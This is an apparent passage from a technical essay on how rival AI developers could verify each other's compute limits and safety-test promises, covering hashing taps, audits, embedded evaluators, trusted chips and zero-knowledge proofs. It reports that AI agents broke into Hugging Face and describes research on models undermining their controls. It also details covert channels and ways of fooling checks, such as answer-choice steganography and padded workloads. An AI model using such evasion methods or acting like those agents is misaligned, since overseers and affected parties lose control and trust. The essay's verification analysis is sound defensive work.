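2. The tap signs the hashes and sends B nothing else. It leaves out even the time, because a rigged tap could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp. A and B each note when a hash arrives.
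3. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives A a copy of everything B receives. A recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has told B nothing more.
4. A keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that lists what each range of hashes contains, such as a checkpoint from 3 May.

A rigged tap might still signal to B through tiny changes in the brightness or timing of the light. The hashes therefore pass through A's relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again and sends the hashes on at irregular times. Another splitter returns the relay's output to B's equipment, so B can check that A hasn't altered any hashes.

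Months later, B can examine a sample:

1. B picks hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room inside A's data centre, along a cable that carries signals in one direction only.
2. A supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and everything needed to repeat the work: the chip model, the software versions, the weights, the way A divided the work among chips, and the batch size (the number of inputs the chips processed together).
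3. The room contains at least three computers from different suppliers. A trusts one, B trusts another, and an outside party trusts the third. Each hashes A's data and compares the result with the hashes B chose.
4. Each computer has the work repeated and compares the outcome with the one A recorded.
5. Each applies the agreed rules, for example by checking whether the work was training and which model it belonged to.
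6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a very short answer leaves the room on a cable that both sides can read. If they disagree, nothing leaves.

The three computers can be simple, and so easier to secure, because they run the heavy arithmetic on ordinary AI chips that nobody has to trust. The computers give these chips the inputs but not the result A claimed, so a rigged chip can't fake a match.

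A check can fail in three ways. If A can't produce data that match a hash, A has failed outright. If the repeated work gives a different result, A may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so someone has to investigate. Someone also has to investigate if the computers disagree with each other. B could rig its own computer to disagree, and each such fault could pass B one bit of information about A's secrets, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how many faults to tolerate.

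Cankaya illustrates this with a single customer's question to a model. Chips that answer questions can be tapped in groups of a few hundred, because little more than text has to enter or leave each group. Training is harder to capture, since thousands of chips exchange corrections to the weights at every step. B would need either a perimeter around A's whole cluster or taps on the much faster cables inside it, which would probably record only a random part of the traffic. Engineers are still testing whether simple glass splitters work reliably on those cables.

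With one perimeter around the whole cluster, the tap would record the data going in and the weights coming out, but not the 116 days of arithmetic in between. To give B intermediate points to check, A would also have to seal its checkpoints on a schedule, as in the weekly Merkle trees.

### A gateway for everything that enters or leaves

A can still hide messages in its traffic even if a tap hashes all of it. For instance, every internet connection carries a port number, which the sender can largely choose. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit, so a thousand connections a second can carry about 10 megabytes a day. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway to close such channels where a data centre connects to the outside world.

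The gateway overwrites every freely chosen field with a random number. Either A or B could hide messages in numbers it chose alone, so they generate the numbers jointly, using a version of the coin toss used to decide whose model to test first. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because A could otherwise signal through the time between packets. The gateway hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to B.

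A and B have to choose how many packets to cover with one hash. If each packet had its own hash, B would collect an enormous number of hashes and could guess the contents of many of the packets. A packet that carries a single token of a model's answer has only about 200,000 possible contents if its other fields are predictable, so B could hash them all and look for a match, as it could with an unprotected test score. Hashing a hundred packets together prevents this. But if one hash covered a whole month, A would have to repeat a month's work to answer a single challenge.

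Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with a wasteful 200 bytes of overhead per token. A year of that traffic comes to 1.26 × 10^18 bytes, which would fill 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The gateway is still only a design. The only prototype result comes from a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, around 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that rewrite packets at that speed, and the authors expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. That seems plausible for the individual parts, but we can learn little from such a slow simulation about how well the combination would resist a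 state trying to defeat it.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the later check tolerates small numerical differences, A can sometimes choose between two almost equally likely words and encode a message in the choices. The paper estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token even after checks. At that rate, A could smuggle out a 2-terabyte model in about 37 days if its 25,000 chips did nothing but answer questions at full speed. The gateway also only makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, and doesn't show that no secret work took place.

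### How many records does B need to check?

The sampling rule from the zero-knowledge design applies to sealed records too. If a fraction f of A's records is false, k independent random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and B needs 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. In general, if a fraction f of the records is false, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

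Sampling again suits a compute limit, because a violation has to be large. A's cluster can do about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would use nearly a third of that, and if A disguised it as other work, nearly a third of its records would be false. Eight random checks would catch A with 95% probability.

How long a check takes depends on the size of the record. If A divides the year into a thousand equal records, a room with 250 chips needs about 36 days to repeat one, so eight checks take most of a year. With a million records, each check takes under an hour, and B could do 300 in eleven days. Smaller records require more bookkeeping, because every record needs a starting point from which someone can repeat it.

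The formula also makes several assumptions that A could try to break. One is that A doesn't know B's choices until it has sealed everything. In a scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, the developer seals its checkpoints after every pass through the training data, and B then immediately makes its random choices for that pass. This saves storage, because the developer can delete whatever B didn't pick. But if the total number of checks is fixed at ten, a developer who has seen the tenth knows that it can invent the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of a check, so that the developer can't use past choices to predict future ones.

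The records must also link to each other and to the finished model, or A could seal honest segments from one run and present the model from another. In Su and colleagues' design, the sealed state that ends one interval also starts the next, the first state must match the declared starting weights, and the last must match the finished model.

A false record must also fail when somebody checks it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by fabricating parts of training runs and checking ten segments of each. With 10% of the run missing, the formula predicts that at most 35% of the fakes will pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. With 30% missing, the prediction was 3% and the result was 2 to 4%. With half missing, none passed. For almost all the fakes that did unexpectedly well, none of the ten checks happened to land on an invented segment. In one case, a check landed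 on a segment whose first 35 steps were real and whose last 15 were missing, and the segment passed because the tolerance was too loose.

These experiments support the formula, but the models had at most 500,000 weights, and nobody tried to forge records designed to pass re-execution. The same tests showed that B can't save effort by checking only summary statistics. Given one fabricated run and one honest one, the statistical detectors identified the fake at most 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

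Random checks are much less likely to catch small changes. If A altered a single segment to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, B would catch it only by picking that segment. The chance of that in these experiments was between 1.5% and 12%.

### How close is close enough?

Repeating a segment on other chips may not give exactly the same numbers, so B has to decide what counts as a match. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect of changing only the batch size. On a graphics chip, results shifted by up to about 10^−7 with 32-bit numbers and 10^−4 with 16-bit numbers. When nothing changed, repeated runs were identical.

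This suggests that much of the apparent randomness is just missing information. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this on models answering questions. Once the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work were fixed, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exception was some software for heavily compressed models, in which parts of a chip add to the same total in an order that can vary. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, using a program that imitates their rounding. Getting a detail wrong can matter a lot, since major updates to the software libraries shifted the model's intermediate results by 1 to 5%.

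Exact matching makes rounding errors useful as evidence. If A reported a batch of four inputs but secretly added a fifth, the rounding in the other four could change and reveal the extra input. This doesn't always work. Some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no detectable effect when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

These measurements cover only the use of finished models. For training, Su and colleagues repeat honest runs on ten types of chip, record how far the gradients differ, and reject later work that differs by more. With limits set from the first 100 steps, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. In later tests, they tripled the limits and reused them with other datasets, input lengths, chips and choices of which layers to adjust. The highest rejection rate was 1.1%, after a change of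 dataset.

Even these low rates matter when B makes many checks. At 0.433% per check, 300 independent checks of an honest A would have a 73% chance of producing at least one false rejection. Looser limits reduce false rejections but give A more room to cheat. OVIG isn't guaranteed to detect changes within its limits, though in the paper's tests such changes were too small to alter the model's behaviour in the way the attacker wanted. Those tests adapted existing models, with up to about a billion adjustable weights, and A's run would be at least a thousand times larger.

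More checks can't make up for a badly chosen tolerance. *SciCheck* measures error as a share of the distance the weights moved during a segment, and for one type of model its automatically chosen tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. At 84%, a segment could be mostly wrong and still pass, however often B repeated it. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems built from several components. One repetition can't distinguish a lie from ordinary variation when results naturally vary, so its design repeats the work several times and uses the median difference.

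### Making the hours add up

Sampling tests only the records that A made. To find work that A left out, B can compare the recorded work with the total the cluster could have done, a method called compute accounting. According to Scher and Thiergart, A can leave some hours unverified if it shows that they are too few for a violation.

A's 25,000 chips have 219 million chip-hours in a year. At their usual speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million. A's accounts for the year might look like this:

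| Use | Million chip-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 62.5 | Repeated samples |
| Customers' questions | 100 | Repeated samples |
| Chips switched off for repair | 20 | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 36.5 | None |
| Total | 219 | |

The unexplained chip-hours are enough for about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well short of a full secret run but slightly above B's alarm threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so A would have to account for nearly 2 million more chip-hours to get below it.

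Petrie and colleagues describe the same calculation in FLOP for chips with guarantee processors. Signed receipts for all the jobs would have to add up to the cluster's full capacity, and each would have to show that its job contributed nothing to a forbidden run. B could then learn that none of the capacity went to a forbidden run, without seeing the individual jobs.

Re-running samples of the work doesn't show whether A did it inefficiently on purpose. Suppose A could have answered its customers' questions in 65 million chip-hours but slowed the work down and declared 100 million. Every sample would still match, because the answers are correct. With the 35 million spare chip-hours and the 36.5 million unexplained ones, A could do 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP and break the limit. B therefore needs to know how fast an honest operator would have done the work, which is the same unsolved problem of estimating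 utilisation. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody has good tests for programs and data designed to fool partial re-execution.

Scher and Thiergart propose a solution for some chips. If the links between groups of chips are too slow, those groups can't take part in a large training run, however inefficiently they do their declared work. A could put its customer service on such chips, and B could then stop worrying about the 35 million padded hours. But A couldn't use those chips for training when it had few customers.

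Power meters provide a partly independent check on the total. Suppose a busy chip and its cooling use 1 kilowatt, and a chip that is switched off uses nothing. If A says 2,500 of its 25,000 chips were off for repair in August and the rest were busy, the site should have drawn about 22.5 megawatts. A reading of 25 megawatts would suggest that those chips were running. A reading that matches A's account proves less, because A could have been training a secret model on chips it said were busy with customers. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of a given job as an open problem, and suitable sensors may still have to be designed.

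Cankaya suggests checking memory as well, because a secret run has to keep its weights somewhere. B could have A fill all the spare memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. A server reads its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a delay would suggest that A had stored the data elsewhere and used the memory for something else. Nobody has yet shown that an outside device can measure this timing difference between servers.

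### What an outsider could conclude

If a third developer, C, obtained B's signed hashes, A's signed declarations and the answers that left the room, C could establish some things, but not everything, without trusting anyone's equipment.

| Conclusion | Are the records enough? | What else C has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A's own declared total breaks the limit | Yes | Nothing |
| Data that A now produces are the data it sealed | Yes, once C has the data | Nothing |
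| A particular segment is false | Only if C can get its data and repeat it | Otherwise, the room |
| The sampled work ran as declared | No | The room |
| The hashes cover all the traffic | No | The taps, the wiring and the guards |
| The cluster did no other large job | No | The taps, the room, the meters and the estimates of efficiency |

Nothing here would reveal a cluster that A never declared.

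If only B's tap signs the hashes, B could use the tap's key to sign a hash of random data and accuse A of losing the original. For the hashes to serve as evidence, A's relay should therefore sign each one as well, like the second unit in Sandia's chain of signatures. This would also stop A from denying that a hash is genuine.

B doesn't have to take anyone else's word for a clean result, because B has its own computer in the room and no answer gets out unless that computer agrees. For B, the room therefore differs from an arbitrator, although like one it works even when nobody has complained. C has no computer there, so it has to trust that at least one of the three was honest.

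The same rule gives A a veto. If B's computer finds a violation, A can rig its own to disagree, and the room will output nothing. B would know something was wrong but would have no verdict to show anyone. The agreement could let a judge order a second test of the same data on new machines and treat a refusal as a breach. That would work because the evidence still exists. But if somebody bypassed a tap during the training run, the judge would have no record of the missing traffic to examine.

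## Trusted arbitrators: inspectors, evaluators and sealed hardware

An inspector working in A's building might see somebody bypass a network tap as it happens.

An arbitrator can also hold both sides' secrets. B wants to keep its test questions from A, which could otherwise train its model on them, and A won't give B its weights, so neither can run the test alone. A laboratory that both trust can take the questions and the weights, run the test, and report only the score.

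Some disputes call for judgement and cannot be settled by repeating a computation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks of its own systems. The Californian nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed part of the August 2026 report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

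An arbitrator can also sometimes step in before any harm is done. The lawyer in the car sale could protect Alice because the car had only one title. A laboratory that holds A's weights until the tests are over can't stop A from releasing another copy. To have the lawyer's power over A, an arbitrator must control something that A can't copy, such as the weekly licences for its chips.

### Evaluators inside the companies

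Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That problem arose in development, long before the final version.

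In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These evaluators are arbitrators because they would have work to do even if nobody disputed anything.

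Anthropic's terms are the more generous so far. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval to publish.

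On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them.

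OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, and may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

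Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. These terms would also be too narrow for B, because an evaluator who sees only the records A has selected can check A's account of a training run but has little chance of discovering a run that A left out.

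The best published example of what deep access can produce is a METR study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the September promises, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish calls it separate from them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

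Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. If METR inspected A, B would be in the same position as the public, because it would get only a conclusion and a description of what was missing.

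### How much an auditor can conclude

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The third column paraphrases the paper's examples.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to the model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment |
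| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the model's internals, compute records, staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule for this model | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, logs and decisions, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed threshold | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion, rigged hardware |
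| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of cheating and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-2 audit might be enough for A and B's promise about safety tests if B worried only that A would be careless. But auditors at this level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. The promise about compute needs at least AAL-3, because B has to know about runs that A didn't declare.

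Even then, B may not be satisfied. Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. They created AAL-4 partly with an agreement between the United States and China in mind.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. This timeline looks optimistic given the arrangements of autumn 2026. At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision, but METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, and its first alignment assessment at OpenAI concentrates on a single training run.

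### Promised and required audits

Embedded evaluators depend on the company's continued cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that promises independent evaluations (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the accord is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

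The EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when the provider's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or when the Office needs to investigate a serious risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The provider doesn't choose these experts or negotiate what they may report to the Office. Under Article 93, the Office can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. However, if A and B belonged to rival states outside the EU, they might not accept the Office as neutral. The Office also has no resident inspectors in their data centres.

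Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Annual audits would be too infrequent for A and B unless the auditor also had reliable records of the months in between, because A's 116-day run could begin and end between two audits.

### Schneier's five drawbacks

Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, lists cost, delay and the risk of attack among the problems with using arbitrators on computer networks. He also says that suspicious parties may not find anyone they both trust, and that the arbitrator becomes a bottleneck because every transaction has to go through it.

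Cost is the smallest of these problems for AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Continuous audits at the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer with A's cluster could afford that, since it is a few per cent of the $100 million training budget assumed in the zero-knowledge design.

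Finding someone whom both sides trust is much harder. The developers have chosen the embedded evaluators themselves, and some evaluators have other reasons to please the developers. Anthropic will pay its first choice, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide). Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may want to be invited back.

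Such evaluators can still reach conclusions the company doesn't want. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and publicly concluded that part of it didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. That record could reasonably reassure B somewhat, but B would want a say in choosing the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pays for the audit at AAL-3. A and B could also agree on ten acceptable laboratories and use their coin-toss protocol to pick one, so that neither could choose a lenient one.

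Delay matters more here than in a car sale. METR worked at Anthropic for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. In that time, A's cluster could do 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, two thirds of the amount that requires notice. An arbitrator who reports only at the end would be too slow to stop a forbidden run, so A and B need one who watches continuously and can report a breach the same day.

In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. But delaying a report that A had broken its compute promise would give A more time to train, so the agreement should exempt such reports from any waiting period.

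Evaluators' limited capacity is already a bottleneck. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and has investigated incidents at both. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. More evaluators could share the work, but training them would take time, and each new one would have to earn A and B's trust.

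Finally, a laboratory that holds both A's and B's weights is a better target for thieves than either developer, and even an honest evaluator might carry ideas from one to the other. The weights are less likely to leak if the laboratory's staff work in A's building on computers that A supplies, but A then controls the machines they use to look for evidence against it.

### Chips as arbitrators

A and B could replace the laboratory with a trusted execution environment. For a safety test, this sealed area of a chip would work roughly like this:

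1. At the factory, the chip maker installs a private key in the chip and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The chip loads the test program and signs a hash of it. A and B compare this hash with that of the program they both approved.
3. If it matches, A sends its weights and B its questions, each encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
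4. The chip runs the test and signs the score, together with hashes of the weights, the questions and the program.
5. B checks the chip's signature, and then checks the maker's signature on the certificate.

The last check is the weak point, because the maker could sign a certificate for a key that A keeps on an ordinary computer. B would think it was dealing with a sealed chip, while A could read the secret questions and make up the score. The maker is therefore an arbitrator too, even though it never sees the weights or the questions and may not know that the test is taking place.

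The chip would reduce the delay and the bottleneck of a human laboratory, because A and B could use as many chips as they needed. But it makes the single point of attack worse, because stealing the maker's certificate key would let someone falsify tests on any number of supposed chips, whereas bribing one laboratory affects only the tests done there. A and B shouldn't keep the test chip in a building that either of them controls, because current versions may not withstand skilled attackers.

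The chip also can't exercise judgement. It runs only a fixed set of questions, whereas a human evaluator who sees an odd answer can ask a follow-up question.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested an evaluation of this kind on Nvidia H100 chips, using OpenMined software that protected both sides' data. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. The method may work for a large model such as A's, but nobody has shown this publicly.

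### Several arbitrators

A and B can rely less on any one arbitrator by using several and requiring a certain number of them to agree. Suppose A may release its model only if at least k of n laboratories approve it. A then has to corrupt k laboratories to get a dangerous model approved, and B has to corrupt n − k + 1 to block a safe one.

If each side has a 10% chance of secretly controlling any given laboratory, and these chances are independent, the risks are as follows:

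| Rule | Chance that A can force approval | Chance that B can block approval |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring everyone to approve protects B very well but makes it easy for B to harass A. A simple majority treats the two risks equally.

The protection offered by the two-of-three rule depends on the laboratories being independent. If there is a 5% chance that A controls all three at once, perhaps because A is their main source of income, A's chance of forcing approval rises from 2.8% to 7.7%. Adding more laboratories with the same dependence on A could not bring this below 5%. Brundage and colleagues therefore require several teams with no shared dependencies at AAL-4, which is a strict condition because the same few evaluators keep reappearing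 in this field.

A related method, called secret sharing, lets A and B store sensitive records so that no single arbitrator can open them. In a toy example, the key to A's encrypted training logs is 7. A calculates 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, divides each result by 11, and gives each of three arbitrators one of the remainders, which are 0, 4 and 8. Any two arbitrators can work out the multiplier and recover the key. The first two would see that the value rose by 4 between x = 1 and x = 2, so they would subtract 4 from 0 to get −4, then add 11 to get 7. One arbitrator alone learns nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 10 could produce its number with some multiplier.

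With real keys, a thief would have to steal shares from two arbitrators to read the logs, and the logs would remain readable if one arbitrator lost its share. But A could hand out useless shares, so the arbitrators should check early that they can decrypt a harmless sample.

### Chips from rival makers

The same idea works for machines. The sealed room for checking A's records had three computers from different suppliers, and A and B could run the safety test on sealed chips from two rival makers, one that A trusts and one that B trusts. B would accept the result only if the score was below the line on both chips. Comparing pass or fail rather than exact scores avoids most rounding problems, though a model very close to the line might still pass on one chip and fail on the other.

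Two chips protect B against a false pass better than they protect A's weights. A would have to corrupt both chip makers to fake a pass, but each chip needs a full copy of the weights, so B could steal them by corrupting one maker. A might therefore insist that both chips stay in a room whose only outgoing connection carries the final answer.

The two makers may also be less independent than they appear, since both could depend on TSMC's factories, as most makers of advanced chips do. An older, slower chip made in another company's factory might be a better second check than a fast one from the same production line. The tests would take longer to run, but they need far less computation than training.

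### Telling the arbitrator less

A will accept an arbitrator more readily if the arbitrator learns less. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing an audit among specialists who each see only one area, or examining the most sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated place for analysing secrets. Companies use similar arrangements when they consider a merger. For A, one team could read the compute logs and another could test the model, with neither seeing the training data. But someone still has to combine the findings, because a mismatch between two areas may be the only sign of cheating.

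The sealed chip can limit leaks more strictly by outputting only a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Each test then reveals at most about 6.7 bits. A 2-terabyte model contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so even a malicious program would need over two trillion tests to leak all of it. But it could leak a short secret, such as one training setting, in a few tests, so A should limit how often B can run them.

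Limiting what the arbitrator sees helps A, while limiting what it publishes makes B rely on it more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on evaluators' opaque judgement about whether AI systems might escape human control. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies don't make standardised claims about it that someone could verify. If METR says that a model is safe but can't show why, other experts can't find any mistakes in its reasoning.

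B can accept a much shorter report on compute than on safety if it trusts the measurements, because the compute claim is just that a single number is below an agreed threshold. For safety, the arbitrators could give a full report to a small oversight body that both sides accept, as Brundage and colleagues propose at AAL-3, and a redacted one to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if A refuses access without a good reason.

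## Safety-testing promises, clause by clause

A and B's second promise says that each will run an agreed test suite on a model's final weights before releasing it, and will release it only if the score is below an agreed line. Suppose the suite has 100 questions, the line is 30, and A announces on 1 June that its new model scored 24 and is going on sale. B can rely on that announcement only if seven things are true:

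1. The agreed tests ran.
2. They ran on these weights.
3. They ran before the release.
4. The score was 24.
5. The system on sale is the one A tested.
6. The tests drew out what the model can do.
7. A acted on the result.

Cryptography is strong on the first four and helps with the fifth. It has very little to offer on the sixth.

### Fixing the weights and the dates

A can seal its final weights on 3 May by posting their hash on a public board, as it could with its notices of large runs. This proves that A had the weights by 3 May, but not that it got them recently, because A could have posted the hash of a year-old file.

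B's test questions can show that the test was recent, because nobody can answer them before seeing them. For example, if A seals the weights on 3 May, receives the questions on 10 May and posts the hash of its answers on 12 May, anyone can check that the test took place between 10 and 12 May. *zkLLMPoT* also has the developer seal the model before the auditor picks the test material, so that the developer can't train the sealed model to pass.

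A could try to get around this by sealing many models. Suppose it makes twenty variants, each of which would give a dangerous answer to 35% of all the questions B might ask. On a test of 100 questions, the number of dangerous answers a variant gives will typically differ from 35 by about 5. If the twenty scores were independent, the lowest would average about 26, and A could open only that variant. B should therefore accept only one hash before each test.

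These dates are good evidence in a dispute because B can keep A's signed hash. The board's operator sees only hashes, so A can post the same hash on several boards, and nobody has to rely on a single operator.

The word "release" causes more trouble than the dates. A could run an untested model internally for months, with the risks that Apollo warns about, without breaking the promise as written, and B would need an insider to find out.

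### Proving a score

A general tool for proving test scores has existed since 2024, when South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to build one for almost any neural network. It works in four steps:

1. A converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
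2. A runs the model on every test question in the ordinary way and keeps the answers.
3. For each question, A makes a zero-knowledge proof that weights with the published hash produce that answer.
4. A publishes the bundle of proofs, or makes one further proof that covers them all and reveals only the score.

The bundle takes fewer resources, but it exposes every answer. A rival could train a copycat model on the answers to an ordinary benchmark, and the answers to a weapons test might be dangerous. A and B would therefore want the version that reveals only the score.

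In that version, A also has to prove that the answers were marked correctly. For a multiple-choice question, the proof only has to compare two letters. South and colleagues give programming tests as a much harder case, because the proof would have to cover running the code that the model wrote. If a second model marks essays, A would have to seal and prove that model's work too.

If A sends a false proof, B's check fails immediately and A gains nothing. So the narrow claim "these sealed weights scored 24 on these questions" meets both of Schneier's conditions for a self-enforcing protocol, which very little else in A and B's promises does. B can also forward the proof to anyone. But A can still release the model without offering any proof, in which case B can notice the breach but can't undo it.

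ZkAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), starts earlier, at training. The developer first proves that it trained the sealed weights on a sealed dataset, then proves the answer to a question about both. B could use this to check whether any of its old test questions appeared in A's training data, which it can't learn from the hash of the weights. But A has to prove the training run, which is estimated to cost billions of dollars to do in full at A's scale. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists the models ZkAudit supported as the small image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model.

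### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

South and colleagues experimented with a language model that had 250,000 weights. Proving a single step of its output took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key. They called their system "extremely slow" and unsuitable for frontier models.

Proof systems have improved greatly since then. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that handles a model with 32 billion weights on one graphics chip, and compares it with FlashProve, a system Anthropic published in November 2026. FlashProve works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token.

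| System | Largest language model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
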